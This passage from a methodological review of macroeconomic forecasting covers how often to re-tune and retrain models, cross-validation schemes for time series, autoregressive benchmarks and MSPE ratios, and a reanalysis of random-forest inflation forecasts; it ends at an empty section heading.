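Tuning every 24 months requires 13 searches per horizon, or 78,000 fits across all horizons, whereas tuning every month requires 312 searches per horizon. Both policies also require 3,744 refits on the whole window, one for each origin and horizon. At one second per fit, tuning every month takes about 22 days of computing, and tuning every 24 months takes less than one day.

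Even a single search can take a lot of computation if it scores each candidate on a long series of forecasts. The grid in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* has 8,640 combinations of settings and loss functions. (The paper counts about 11,520, apparently because it allows for four activation functions where its table lists three.) Each combination needs a new fit for every month of the 20-year validation period, about two million fits in all. The paper saves time by starting each month's training from the previous month's coefficients, which cuts the passes through the data from 500 to 100.

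A simple case suggests how much accuracy an outdated setting might lose. Take a ridge regression with p predictors that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other in the window. Each has a true coefficient of size b, and the noise has variance s². The regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. With R observations, estimation then adds

p × (λ²b² + Rs²) / (R + λ)²

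to the MSPE, and the best penalty is λ = s²/b². With 60 predictors, 30 years of monthly data, s² = 1 and b² = 1/360, the best penalty is 360 and the MSPE is 1.083. Halving or doubling the penalty raises the MSPE by only 0.9%, while removing it raises the MSPE by 7.7%. If the noise variance doubles, the best penalty doubles too, but keeping the old one costs only 0.7%. So it matters a lot to have roughly the right penalty, and much less to keep adjusting it. Re-tuning every year or two may therefore lose little accuracy, unless the relation between the predictors and the target changes sharply.

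In this formula, the best λ does not depend on R because the regression sums the squared errors. Many software packages average them instead, which makes the best penalty proportional to 1/R. With those packages, a penalty held fixed while the window grows becomes too strong.

### Experiments on how often to retrain

Forecasters can also save computing time by re-estimating the coefficients less often. This is a separate decision from re-tuning, although people use "retraining" and "updating" for both. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) use "update" to mean both choosing a model's form and estimating its parameters. They argue that updating every period may be unnecessary for models of a single series.

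*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) studies the re-estimation of global models, which are trained on thousands of series at once, using daily sales of Walmart products and weekly sales by online retailers. Ten types of model stayed about as accurate when retrained less often, with much less computation.

In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti added daily series from finance, industry and other fields, and compared global models with single-series ones. The test lasted a year, and retraining ranged from weekly to never. Without retraining, the global models' errors rose by less than 5%, and some fell. Because the error measure is a root mean square, this is a rise of up to about 10% in MSPE. Forecasts of whole probability distributions worsened more when retraining was infrequent. The errors of the single-series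 models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA (an extension of the autoregression), rose steadily as retraining became less frequent.

The single-series result conflicts somewhat with Spiliotis and Petropoulos's argument. The single-series result is more relevant to macroeconomic forecasters because they usually fit a separate model to each target. Re-estimating an autoregression takes almost no time, so they have little reason to skip it.

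None of Zanotti's results show how often to re-tune. The second study left out tuning because its computing costs were high and it was expected to help little. It took hyperparameters from top entries in forecasting competitions where possible, and otherwise used software defaults. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) chose settings the same way for averages of several models, and again found that retraining less often cut computing costs while barely reducing accuracy, especially for single-value forecasts. The winning settings became known only after competitions on the same datasets, so a forecaster at the start of the test year could not have used them. This matters little for comparing retraining schedules, since every schedule used the same settings, but it may make all the models look more accurate than they would have been in real time.

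### Unstable choices

The chosen settings can change a lot from one forecast origin to the next. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used an information criterion to estimate the number of factors in their UK data at successive dates, and found two factors from 2009 to 2015, four from then until 2020, and between seven and nine during the pandemic. The extra factors may reflect real changes in the economy, but a factor that first appears in a few extreme months is hard to estimate.

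The choice of predictors can be even less stable. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* cites work by Christine De Mol and colleagues, who found that lasso forecasts were about as good as those from ridge regression, but that the lasso's selection of predictors was unstable. When many series move together, the lasso can swap one for another with almost no effect on the fit. Song and Bickel add that strong dependence over time leaves less new information in each observation, which makes the selection sensitive to small changes in the data.

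A method can forecast well even if its chosen settings are unstable. In the ridge example, the penalty could jump between half and twice its best value and barely affect the MSPE. But if a method's forecasts also jump when its settings do, the forecaster may be following noise. Plotting the chosen settings over time helps to reveal this, and helps readers understand a sudden change in accuracy by showing whether the settings changed at the same date.

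### Grids and random seeds

A search can use only past data and still benefit from hindsight, because the researcher decides today which candidates to include. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use a neural network that closely follows a design from a 2019 finance paper, but their forecasts start in 2008. They also give most of their machine-learning methods eight factors, the number their criterion selects on the full sample to September 2020. In 2009 it selected two. The match may be a coincidence, and the elastic net can drop unneeded factors, but a forecaster in 2009 would have had less reason to include eight.

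Such hindsight is difficult to avoid completely. A wide grid helps because the researcher does not need to know in advance roughly where the best value lies. The researcher can also calculate the range from the data in the window. For the elastic net, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues search penalties from zero up to the value at which all coefficients become zero.

Random seeds add another source of variation. Neural networks start training from random values and random forests draw random samples, so two runs with the same data and settings give different forecasts. If each candidate runs only once, the search may pick one that happened to get a good seed. Lian and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging each version's errors over three seeds. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues average the forecasts of five networks instead. For squared errors, the two approaches are linked by

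average error of the single runs = error of the average forecast + variance between the runs

so averaging the forecasts always gives the smaller figure. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first describes a forecaster who runs one network, and the second describes one who runs several and combines them. Reporting only the best seed would be another form of tuning on the test period.

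### Equal effort for the benchmark

A comparison is unfair if the researcher tunes the new method carefully but gives the autoregression a fixed number of lags. The autoregression can have fewer candidates because it has only one setting, but the researcher should choose its lag order from a sensible range, as often as for the other methods and using the same data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this in the COVID-19 study, choosing the autoregression's lags again every month.

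In the volatility study, by contrast, the autoregression always has five lags, while the LSTM is the best of nine versions. Besides this uneven tuning, the results suggest that the researchers computed the autoregressive forecasts incorrectly. The autoregression's squared error was 76% higher than that of the persistence forecast, which an autoregression can reproduce by setting its first coefficient to 1 and the rest to zero. With nearly 2,800 observations in even the first window, it should have forecast at least about as well as persistence.

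The better statistical model in that study uses averages over three and six observations, which makes it a six-lag autoregression with restricted coefficients. The LSTM's MSPE is 0.46 times that of the five-lag autoregression, but 0.87 times that of the restricted six-lag model.

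## Validation blocks inside each estimation window

The hyperparameter search inside each window depends on how the researcher scores the candidates. Each scoring method relies on different assumptions about how strongly neighbouring observations depend on each other and how much the relation between predictors and target changes within the window.

### Ways to score a candidate

An information criterion scores the fit to the whole window and adds a penalty for each coefficient. For a regression with n training pairs, k coefficients and a sum of squared residuals SSR, the two common criteria are

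AIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + k × ln(n)

and the researcher keeps the candidate with the lowest value. In the earlier example of a 12-month forecast from December 1989, there were 348 training pairs. An extra coefficient must then reduce the SSR by at least 0.6% to lower the AIC, and by 1.7% to lower the BIC. Either criterion takes only one fit per candidate, but it needs a count of coefficients, which has no obvious equivalent for a random forest.

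The penalties also assume uncorrelated errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, a useless predictor reduces the SSR by about 0.3% on average (1/348), too little for either criterion to include it. But 12-month targets overlap, which makes the errors correlated. A useless predictor that moves slowly can then reduce the SSR by up to about 3% on average, and both criteria would often include it.

The other methods score predictions of held-back data, so they work for any model.

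| Method | How it scores a candidate | Dependence it allows | Change it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC or BIC | Fit to the whole window, plus a penalty per coefficient | Errors must be uncorrelated | None |
| Last block | Fit on the early part, forecast the latest part | Any, with a gap between the parts | The latest part must resemble the near future |
| Rolling validation | Forecast from several origins inside the window, fitting only on earlier data | Any, with a gap before each forecast | The validation period must resemble the near future |
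| K-fold | Split the pairs at random into K groups and predict each group from the others | Errors must be uncorrelated | None |
| Blocked K-fold | The same, with K unbroken stretches of time | Correlation does harm near the edges of each block | Little |
| Blocked folds with a gap | The same, leaving out the pairs next to the held-out block | Correlation must fade within the gap | Little |

Rolling validation repeats the whole simulation on a smaller scale inside one estimation window. Its training part can expand or roll, and the Stata commands for penalised regression described in *lassopack* (2019) offer both versions. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) also describes a version that scores each fit on all the data after it. The newest observations then count several times, which is useful if they are the best guide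 to the future.

In 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which predicts one observation at a time and leaves the h observations on either side of it out of the training data. Here h is the length of the gap, not the forecast horizon. Racine later showed that this method can fail to find the right model however much data there is. His alternative, hv-block cross-validation, holds out a block of 2v + 1 observations with a gap on either side, and moves the block forward one observation at a time. With 348 pairs and blocks of 25, it takes 324 fits per candidate, compared with five for 5-fold cross-validation.

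People in finance often use purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017. It removes the training pairs whose targets overlap in time with those of the held-out block. It can also add an "embargo", a further gap after the block, because predictors dated soon after the block still reflect what happened during it.

### The gap for a 12-month horizon

Suppose the researcher holds out the latest 87 of the 348 pairs, or one quarter of them. The predictors in the held-out pairs run from October 1981 to December 1988. The first held-out target covers November 1981 to October 1982, so no training target may include November 1981 or any later month.

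The pair dated October 1980 is safe, because its target ends in October 1981. The next pair's target ends in November 1981, one month too late. The same problem affects every pair from November 1980 to September 1981, which makes 11 pairs to drop. The researcher therefore fits each candidate on

348 − 87 − 11 = 250 pairs.

The outer loop uses the same cut-off. Keeping the 11 pairs would train the model on growth up to September 1982, which includes most of a recession that the first validation forecasts are supposed to predict.

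The gap before a held-out block is h − 1 pairs long, and a block in the middle of the window needs an equal gap after it. With five blocks of about 70 pairs, holding out a middle block leaves 348 − 70 − 22 = 256 pairs for fitting. The final refit uses all 348 pairs, including those in the gaps.

In short windows, the gap removes a large share of the training pairs. A ten-year window with a 24-month horizon has only 96 pairs. If the researcher holds out the latest 24 and drops 23 more for the gap, 49 remain. Under blocked 5-fold cross-validation with gaps, holding out a middle block would leave about 31. Settings that suit 31 pairs may be too restrictive for the final fit on 96, because a larger sample usually supports a weaker penalty per observation or a more complex model.

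### When ordinary K-fold is valid

K-fold cross-validation with random groups is valid for a pure autoregression with uncorrelated errors, even though it fits the model on later data to predict earlier data. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed this in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*.

To see why the errors matter, let m be the best possible prediction of a held-out value, e the unpredictable part of that value, and p the prediction of a model fitted without it. The squared error is then

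(m + e − p)² = e² + 2e(m − p) + (m − p)²

The researcher wants to compare candidates on the average of (m − p)², and the average of e² is the same for all of them. The score is therefore fair if the middle term averages zero. If e is correlated with errors in the training set, the fitted model partly predicts e. This makes the middle term negative and the score too low, usually by the most for the most flexible candidates.

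An autoregression with enough lags avoids most of this problem. Each pair contains a value and the previous values that help predict it, so the prediction error is uncorrelated with the errors in other pairs. K-fold cross-validation can then use every pair for both fitting and validation. In simulations, Bergmeir and colleagues found that K-fold compared well with both out-of-sample validation and a form of cross-validation that removes dependent observations.

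The result does not hold if the model leaves out lags that matter, because its errors are then correlated over time. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) makes the same point about any misspecified regression and suggests leaving out one observation at a time, with a gap around it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) endorses ordinary K-fold only for autoregressions without outside predictors. The result also fails for direct forecasts more than one period ahead, because overlapping targets make the errors correlated however many lags the model has.

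Researchers can test the condition with the R function CVar, which runs K-fold on autoregressions and applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation in the residuals. Its documentation, Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, warns against using the cross-validated errors if the test is significant. Including a few too many lags is safer than including too few, because extra lags do not make the errors correlated.

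Lusompa (2025) disputes the result itself in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showing that the middle term is generally not zero in a finite sample, even if the errors cannot be predicted from the past. Suppose May is held out in a monthly autoregression with one lag. The May error is part of May's value, which is also the predictor for June, so if June is in the training set, the fitted coefficient depends on the May error. The last observation in the sample is the only exception, because no later pair uses it as a predictor.

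The bias disappears as the sample grows. Because it differs between candidates, it could reverse the ranking of two of them, but Lusompa does not estimate its size or show how often such reversals happen. He suggests block methods for researchers who are worried about the bias.

### Shuffled folds and the forecast origin

Random folds drawn within the estimation window use no data from after the forecast origin. Predicting 1975 from a model fitted partly on 1980 uses information out of order, but the forecast for 1990 is still fair because a forecaster in December 1989 had data for both years. If the folds lead to a poor choice of hyperparameters, the error on the test sample will be larger, as it would have been for a real forecaster using the same procedure. The researcher should not, however, report the cross-validation score as an estimate of forecast accuracy.

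The choice can be very poor when targets overlap. Suppose growth over 12 months is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises, each with a variance of 1. No method can then beat a forecast of the mean, which has an MSPE of 12. Now consider a method flexible enough to copy the target of the training pair nearest in time. A random forest could come close to this if it had slow-moving predictors that reveal the approximate date.

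With five random folds, about 96% of held-out pairs have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The neighbour's target shares eleven of its twelve months with the held-out target, so a forecast that copies it is wrong by two monthly surprises and has an MSPE of 2. In a real forecast, the latest known target shares no months with the one to predict, and copying it gives an MSPE of 24. Choosing a method with shuffled folds would therefore favour copying over the mean, even though copying has twice the mean's MSPE in real forecasts. Blocked folds with a gap of 11 pairs would score copying correctly.

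Even without overlap, shuffled folds test an easier task than forecasting. Predicting a month from data on both sides of it is more like filling in a missing value. If a coefficient drifts steadily, its average over earlier and later months is about right for a month in the middle, but out of date for the month after the window ends. *Forecasting* (2020) adds that many forecasting methods work through a series in order and cannot easily handle the gaps that random folds leave.

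### A test on US macroeconomic data

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the main options in a large simulation. They used 134 monthly US series from 1960 to 2017 from FRED-MD, a public dataset from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Their five targets were industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, housing starts, and the spread between the ten-year Treasury rate and the federal funds rate. They used an expanding window to forecast each target 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead for the 456 months from 1980 to 2017, and re-tuned the hyperparameters every two years.

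They tuned an autoregression and a factor model in four ways: with BIC, with AIC, with 5-fold cross-validation on random groups, and with validation on the latest 25% of the window. They chose among 1, 3, 6 and 12 lags for the autoregression, and among 48 combinations of lags and factors for the factor model. When validating on the latest block, they re-estimated each candidate every 12 months as they moved through it, leaving a gap to respect the forecast horizon. They describe no such gap for the random folds. The block covered about 5 years at the first forecast origin and about 14 by the end.

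To isolate the effect of tuning, they ran a regression on the 91,200 forecast errors, comparing methods only on the same target, horizon and date. The table shows the change in out-of-sample R² relative to BIC, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. R² here is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the target.

| Tuning method | Both models | Autoregression | Factor model |
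|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | −0.04 (0.80) | 0.24 (0.41) | −0.31 (0.71) |
| Latest 25% | −1.35 (0.80) | −1.26 (0.41) | −1.44 (0.71) |
| AIC | −0.51 (0.80) | −0.37 (0.41) | −0.65 (0.71) |

Tuning on the latest 25% of the estimation window did worst, while 5-fold cross-validation and BIC were about equal. The loss of 1.35 points in R² is small. If the MSPE with BIC were 80% of the target's variance, this loss would raise the MSPE by 1.7%. The loss is statistically significant at the 5% level for each model separately but not for the two pooled. The pooled standard error is larger than either separate one, probably because the pooled regression leaves differences between the two models in its error term.

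The next analysis separates recessions from expansions. The "extra" columns show how much the effect changes in a recession, so the full effect in a recession is the sum of a model's two columns.

| Tuning method | Autoregression, expansions | Autoregression, extra in recessions | Factor model, expansions | Factor model, extra in recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | −0.18 (0.44) | 3.41 (1.25) | −0.49 (0.76) | 1.47 (2.17) |
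| Latest 25% | −1.45 (0.44) | 1.56 (1.25) | −1.07 (0.76) | −3.02 (2.17) |
| AIC | −0.81 (0.44) | 3.61 (1.25) | −0.58 (0.76) | −0.55 (2.17) |

In recessions, the factor model's R² was about 4 points lower with the recent block than with BIC, and 5 points lower than with 5-fold. The autoregression's R² with the recent block matched that with BIC but was 3 points lower than with 5-fold. The standard errors are large, and the test period contains only five recessions. But Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the two kinds of cross-validation across all the models that use them, including random forests and penalised regressions. The recent block did badly in recessions at every horizon for industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate spread. Over the whole test period, 5-fold was at least as good as the recent block for all targets and horizons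 except housing starts and the two-year horizon in models with many predictors, and inflation in models without them.

They attribute this to the best settings changing with the state of the economy. Larger models did better in recessions and smaller ones in expansions, so tuning on a block that covers mostly an expansion can select the wrong size just before a recession. At the start of 2008, for example, the most recent 25% of the window covered 1996–2007, which included one mild recession, while the random folds drew on seven recessions since 1960.

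The explanation is plausible but incomplete. For unemployment and the spread, validation on the recent block selected larger factor models than the other methods did, which should have helped in recessions. Its selections also varied more over time. Part of the loss may therefore come from noise in the selection, because a shorter validation sample ranks models less reliably.

Random folds did surprisingly well, given that most of the targets overlap at horizons beyond one month, which violates the condition of Bergmeir and colleagues. One likely reason is that the autoregression and the factor model are linear and have few settings, so they can't reproduce a neighbouring target as a very flexible method could. The folds may therefore have understated every candidate's error by a similar amount and left the ranking unchanged.

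#### A different result with quarterly data

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend K-fold as the best practice for cross-validation, but their results were less favourable when they repeated the exercise with quarterly US data on GDP, consumption, investment, disposable income and consumer price inflation. For the factor model, 5-fold lowered R² by 8.3 points relative to BIC (standard error 1.8), the recent block lowered it by 6.7 (2.2), and AIC lowered it by 4.7 (1.6). For the autoregression, 5-fold was level with BIC, and the recent block was 1 point better (0.4).

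A quarterly window contains a third as many observations as a monthly one, which makes it easier to choose too large a model. In the monthly data, both kinds of cross-validation tended to select larger factor models than BIC did. BIC's heavier penalty may therefore help in small samples, even though its assumption of uncorrelated errors is wrong for most of these forecasts.

In their later study of the UK, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used BIC for the autoregression and the factor model, and K-fold for the other models. They cite the theory of Bergmeir and colleagues and their own US results in support of K-fold. The longest horizon in the UK study was three months, so the targets overlapped much less than in the US study.

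### When the best setting drifts

The case for a recent block is strongest when the best setting changes gradually. Suppose instead that setting A has a constant true advantage of d over setting B. If the standard error of the estimated advantage is d on the last 25% of the window, it is d/2 on the whole window, which has four times as much data. With normally distributed and independent estimation errors, a researcher would pick A 84% of the time using the recent block and 98% of the time using the whole window.

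Now suppose A's advantage has risen steadily from −d at the start of the window to d at the end. Its average over the whole window is zero, so validating on the whole window selects A half the time. Its average over the latest quarter is 0.75d, and validating on that quarter selects A 77% of the time. The whole window is therefore the better choice for a forecaster who expects little drift, while recent data are better for one who expects a lot, even though the score is noisier.

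Schnaubelt tested this trade-off on artificial series whose autoregressive coefficients, mean or variance changed over time. Each of 1,000 repetitions used the first 80% of a series to estimate a forecasting model's error and the last 20% to measure it. The series in the main experiments had 10,000 observations. When the coefficients, mean and variance stayed constant, cross-validation estimated the error most accurately. When the coefficients changed by around 10% without a repeating cycle, methods that preserve time order had less bias and less variance than cross-validation. Under very strong change, the estimates from a single last block had the lowest variance.

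He found the same pattern when predicting whether a stock would beat the median return, using daily returns on S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015. Random folds gave the worst estimates, and the gap between them and the time-ordered methods was around 10% of the estimated error.

These results do not directly contradict those of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. Schnaubelt measured how well the validation score predicted the later error, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts made with the chosen settings. A score that is 10% too low for every candidate still leads to the right choice. Schnaubelt's series were also far longer than most macroeconomic ones, since a monthly series would need more than 800 years to reach 10,000 observations. A recent block therefore contained enough data to give a fairly precise score.

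One compromise for macroeconomic data is to start rolling validation early in the window, so that it covers several recessions while each forecast still uses only earlier data. The first forecasts then come from models trained on small samples, so validation may select a simpler model than is best for the full window. Blocked folds with a gap avoid this problem, but they partly rely on later data to predict earlier data.

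#### The artificial jackknife

The score from a recent block is noisy partly because it comes from a single path through history. Pellegrino (2020), in *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife*, reduces the noise by repeating the validation on many altered copies of the data. In each copy, he marks d observations as missing rather than deleting them as a standard jackknife does, because deletion would break the order of the time series. He then makes one-step forecasts on an expanding window in each copy, averages the squared errors over all copies, and chooses the hyperparameters with the lowest average.

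A series of 120 months has 7,140 possible copies with two missing values, so the artificial jackknife can average over many more samples than a block jackknife, which removes only blocks of consecutive values. Pellegrino proves that both methods and ordinary rolling validation converge to the true error at the same rate. In finite samples, the artificial jackknife has a lower variance than ordinary rolling validation and, for most choices of d and block length, than the block jackknife. Pellegrino used the artificial jackknife to tune penalised models of weekly exchange-rate returns.

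The method only works with models that can handle missing observations, which excludes many standard machine-learning programs unless the researcher fills in the gaps first. It also multiplies the computation by the number of copies. The theory assumes that the relation between past and future values stays the same, so the method does not protect against drift. All the copies come from the same history, so if that history contains one recession, each copy contains that same recession.

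## The autoregressive benchmark and the MSPE ratio

A method's MSPE depends partly on how hard the target was to predict during the test period. For example, *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) gives a random forest's root mean squared error (RMSE) for Indian inflation as 1.21 before the COVID-19 pandemic and 0.92 afterwards, so its MSPE fell by 42%. That comparison covers only the forest, boosted trees and the lasso, so the fall could mean that the forest improved or that inflation became easier to predict. Dividing the forest's MSPE by that of a simple benchmark over the same dates helps to separate the two explanations.

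### Why an autoregression

An autoregression uses only the past values of the series. If a method with outside predictors has a lower MSPE than the autoregression, the predictors or the model's more flexible form probably improved the forecasts. If its MSPE is higher, the predictors may still be useful, because estimation noise alone can make a larger model less accurate.

Two simpler benchmarks are the random walk, which forecasts that the latest value will continue, and the historical mean. Their relative accuracy depends on how persistent the series is. Suppose a series has a stable mean, variance v, and correlation ρ between values h periods apart. With known coefficients, the MSPEs are v for the mean, 2v(1 − ρ) for the random walk, and v(1 − ρ²) for a direct autoregression with one lag. The table shows each MSPE divided by that of the random walk.

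| Correlation ρ | Random walk | Mean | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.95 |

The random walk does badly when the series has little persistence, and the mean does badly when it has a lot. The autoregression adapts to both cases, which makes it the safest choice if a study has only one benchmark. As the first row shows, a method can halve the random walk's MSPE just by predicting the average. In practice, the autoregression's coefficients must be estimated, and a random walk may beat it if the mean of the series has shifted.

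### Specifying it fairly

A poorly specified autoregression is easy to beat, so the researcher should re-select its lag order at each forecast origin, like any other hyperparameter, and allow it enough lags. For monthly series, a maximum of 12 lags lets the model use the value from the same month of the previous year.

The autoregression and the method compared with it should also have the same data cutoff date. The method may use predictors that appear sooner than the target, such as share prices, but the autoregression must then have the latest value of the target published by that date.

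Both errors must refer to the same target after any transformation. For example, one model might forecast inflation over the next year directly while another adds up twelve monthly forecasts. That is fine as long as the researcher calculates both errors on the annual figure. The test dates must match too, because even a few extra months in the denominator can change the ratio if they include a crisis.

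The study should state whether the autoregressive forecasts are direct or iterated. Marcellino and colleagues found a 5% to 10% difference between the two at a two-year horizon, which is as large as many of the gains that researchers report for new methods. If running both versions takes little computation, researchers can do so and report both ratios.

### A replication with a faulty benchmark

macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)*, part of the documentation for a Python forecasting package, describes what can happen when the benchmark is wrong. The package's developers tried to reproduce *Macroeconomic data transformations matter*, a study of ten US series tested on 1980–2017. Its benchmark is an autoregression with added factors, and a plain autoregression is one of the competitors. At a horizon of one month, the replicated RMSE ratios were within about 0.02 of the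 published ones. At longer horizons the gap grew.

Most of the gap came from the code for the two autoregressive models. A direct forecast of the average change over the next 24 months should use the latest monthly changes as predictors. The program instead treated the 24-month averages as the series and iterated forward from the last available one. A 24-month average is known only when the 24 months are over, so the last one was dated 24 months before the forecast origin. These averages move slowly, so the estimated coefficient was close to one and the program roughly repeated the old value.

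The result was an RMSE of about √2 times the standard deviation of the target, and so an MSPE about twice that of forecasting the mean. The random walk in the first row of the table above has the same result. For the unemployment rate at 24 months, the benchmark's RMSE was 0.1016, compared with 0.068 in the original study. A first fix lowered it to 0.0726 but exposed another bug. The program was dropping the factors, so the benchmark and the plain autoregression gave identical forecasts, with a ratio of exactly 1.000 for every series and horizon. With the factors restored, the RMSE was 0.0665.

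Before these fixes, the benchmark's MSPE for unemployment was 2.3 times as high as it should have been. A method exactly as accurate as the correct benchmark would have had an MSPE ratio of 0.43, wrongly suggesting a large improvement.

The developers also found two errors in how they calculated the ratios. Data for one predictor started only in 1992, and the program scored every method on the dates that all the methods shared. This cut the test period from 1980–2017 to 1992–2017 without warning, even for methods that did not use the predictor. The program now compares each method with the benchmark on the dates those two share. Ratios for methods that cover different periods still can't be compared with each other, because the shorter period leaves out the recessions of the early 1980s.

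The other error was in the denominator. The original study forecasts each 24-month average both directly and by forecasting each month's change and averaging the results. It divides both RMSEs by that of the direct benchmark. The replication had divided the RMSE of the averaged forecasts by that of an averaged benchmark, which was much less accurate for housing starts. At 24 months, this gave the plain autoregression an RMSE ratio of 0.89. With the direct benchmark, the same forecasts had a ratio of 1.57, close to the published 1.48.

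Some simple checks would catch many such errors. A benchmark should not forecast much worse than the mean of past data unless the series has changed a lot. At a horizon of one period, the direct and iterated forecasts should be identical if they use the same lags and data. Comparing the benchmark's RMSE with published figures also helps, but this is possible only when studies report the RMSE alongside the ratios.

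### Converting between ratios

Researchers report the same comparison in three forms:

MSPE ratio = MSPE of the method / MSPE of the benchmark

RMSE ratio = √(MSPE ratio)

Out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSPE ratio

| RMSE ratio | MSPE ratio | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | −0.21 |

A 10% gain in RMSE is a 19% gain in MSPE. Small gains are about twice as large in MSPE as in RMSE. Ratios of mean absolute errors (MAE) can't be converted this way, because their relation to the MSPE ratio depends on how the errors are distributed.

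An R² also needs a stated benchmark. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measure it against the variance of the target, while Capponi and colleagues measure it against a forecast of zero. Suppose the autoregression's MSPE is 0.70 times the variance of the target and the method's is 0.63 times that variance. The method's R² is then 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 relative to the variance, but 1 − 0.63/0.70 = 0.10 relative to the autoregression.

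The same division changes the benchmark in a published table. If a study reports the MSPEs of both the method and the autoregression relative to a random walk, dividing the method's ratio by the autoregression's gives the method's MSPE relative to the autoregression. This works for any horizon, provided all the errors come from the same dates.

### When two months decide the result

Squaring gives large errors a great deal of weight. Suppose a test has 120 monthly forecasts. The autoregression's squared error is 1 in 118 of the months and 36 in the other two. The method's squared error is 1.1 in the 118 months and 20 in the other two. The MSPE ratio is

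(118 × 1.1 + 2 × 20) / (118 × 1 + 2 × 36) = 169.8 / 190 = 0.89

so the method appears to be 11% better. Without the two months the ratio is 1.10, and the method is 10% worse. The ratio of mean absolute errors over all 120 months is 1.02, which also favours the autoregression.

Dropping the two months automatically would be wrong, because if they belong to a financial crisis, a central bank may care more about them than about the other 118. But then there are only two months of evidence that the method is better in a crisis.

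A plot of the cumulative loss differential makes this visible. The loss differential at each date is the autoregression's squared error minus the method's, and the plot shows its running total:

C(t) = [e_AR(R)² − e_M(R)²] + … + [e_AR(t)² − e_M(t)²]

Here e_AR and e_M are the errors of the autoregression and the method. The line rises when the method is more accurate than the autoregression and falls when it is less accurate. If the two unusual months are the 60th and 61st, the line falls by 0.1 a month to −5.9, jumps by 16 twice to 26.1, and then declines to 20.2. Another 202 ordinary months would bring it back to zero.

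The change in height between any two dates gives the result for that period, so readers can see whether a different test period would have reversed the conclusion. A steady climb is more reassuring than one or two jumps. With 12-month targets, a single surprise such as the invasion of Kuwait appears as a steep slope lasting a year. Because the plot uses squared errors, volatile years dominate it just as they dominate the ratio.

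### Random forests and US inflation

Stock and Watson concluded in 2010 that it was very difficult to improve systematically on simple single-series forecasts of inflation. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) argued that machine learning could improve on them, and that random forests did best. Their 2019 working paper and an earlier draft give enough detail to recalculate the gains against each benchmark.

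Medeiros and colleagues forecast monthly US consumer price inflation from 1 to 12 months ahead, and total inflation over the next 3, 6 and 12 months. Their data run from January 1960 to December 2015, and the test covers the 312 months from January 1990. They start with 122 economic series and add four factors. Four lags of each, plus four lags of inflation, make 508 predictors.

They describe the estimation window as rolling with a fixed length, but it has two lengths. It holds 360 − h − p − 1 observations for the forecasts of 1990–2000 and 492 − h − p − 1 for those of 2001–2015, where p is the number of lags. With four lags and a one-month horizon, the lengths are 354 and 486 observations. The window therefore lengthens by 11 years in 2001 and reaches back to 1960 again.

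The three benchmarks are a random walk, a direct autoregression with lags chosen by BIC, and an unobserved-components model. The unobserved-components model splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise, and lets the volatility of the noise change over time. The random forest uses standard settings throughout, with 500 trees and a third of the predictors available at each split.

The next table shows the ratio of each RMSE to the random walk's, using the three-decimal figures in the earlier draft by Medeiros and colleagues. The last column converts these figures into the ratio of the forest's MSPE to the autoregression's.

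| Horizon | Autoregression | Unobserved components | Random forest | Forest/autoregression, MSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.902 | 0.954 | 0.844 | 0.88 |
| 3 months | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.706 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.715 | 0.82 |
| 9 months | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.722 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.685 | 0.83 |
| Total over 12 months | 1.218 | 0.908 | 0.766 | 0.40 |

Across the twelve monthly horizons, the forest's MSPE was 12% to 20% lower than the autoregression's, and 16% lower on average. Ridge regression, which is linear, lowered the MSPE by 12% on average, so most of the improvement did not require a nonlinear model.

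#### What the 30% refers to

The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 30% "in terms of mean squared errors", but its results section reports improvements of almost 30% over the random walk in RMSE. The tables support the RMSE claim, with an average RMSE ratio of 0.73 for the forest. At the monthly horizons, the forest's average gain is 46% over the random walk in MSPE, but only 8% over the autoregression in RMSE.

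The earlier draft adds to the confusion because its RMSE formula omits the square root, but other figures in the study show that the ratios are RMSE ratios. In the test period, monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.268 percentage points and a correlation of 0.415 with the previous month, so the random walk's one-month MSPE should be about 2 × 0.268² × (1 − 0.415) = 0.084. The forest's average squared error was 0.024 lower, so the MSPE ratio is about 0.71, which is the square of 0.844.

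#### How strong were the benchmarks?

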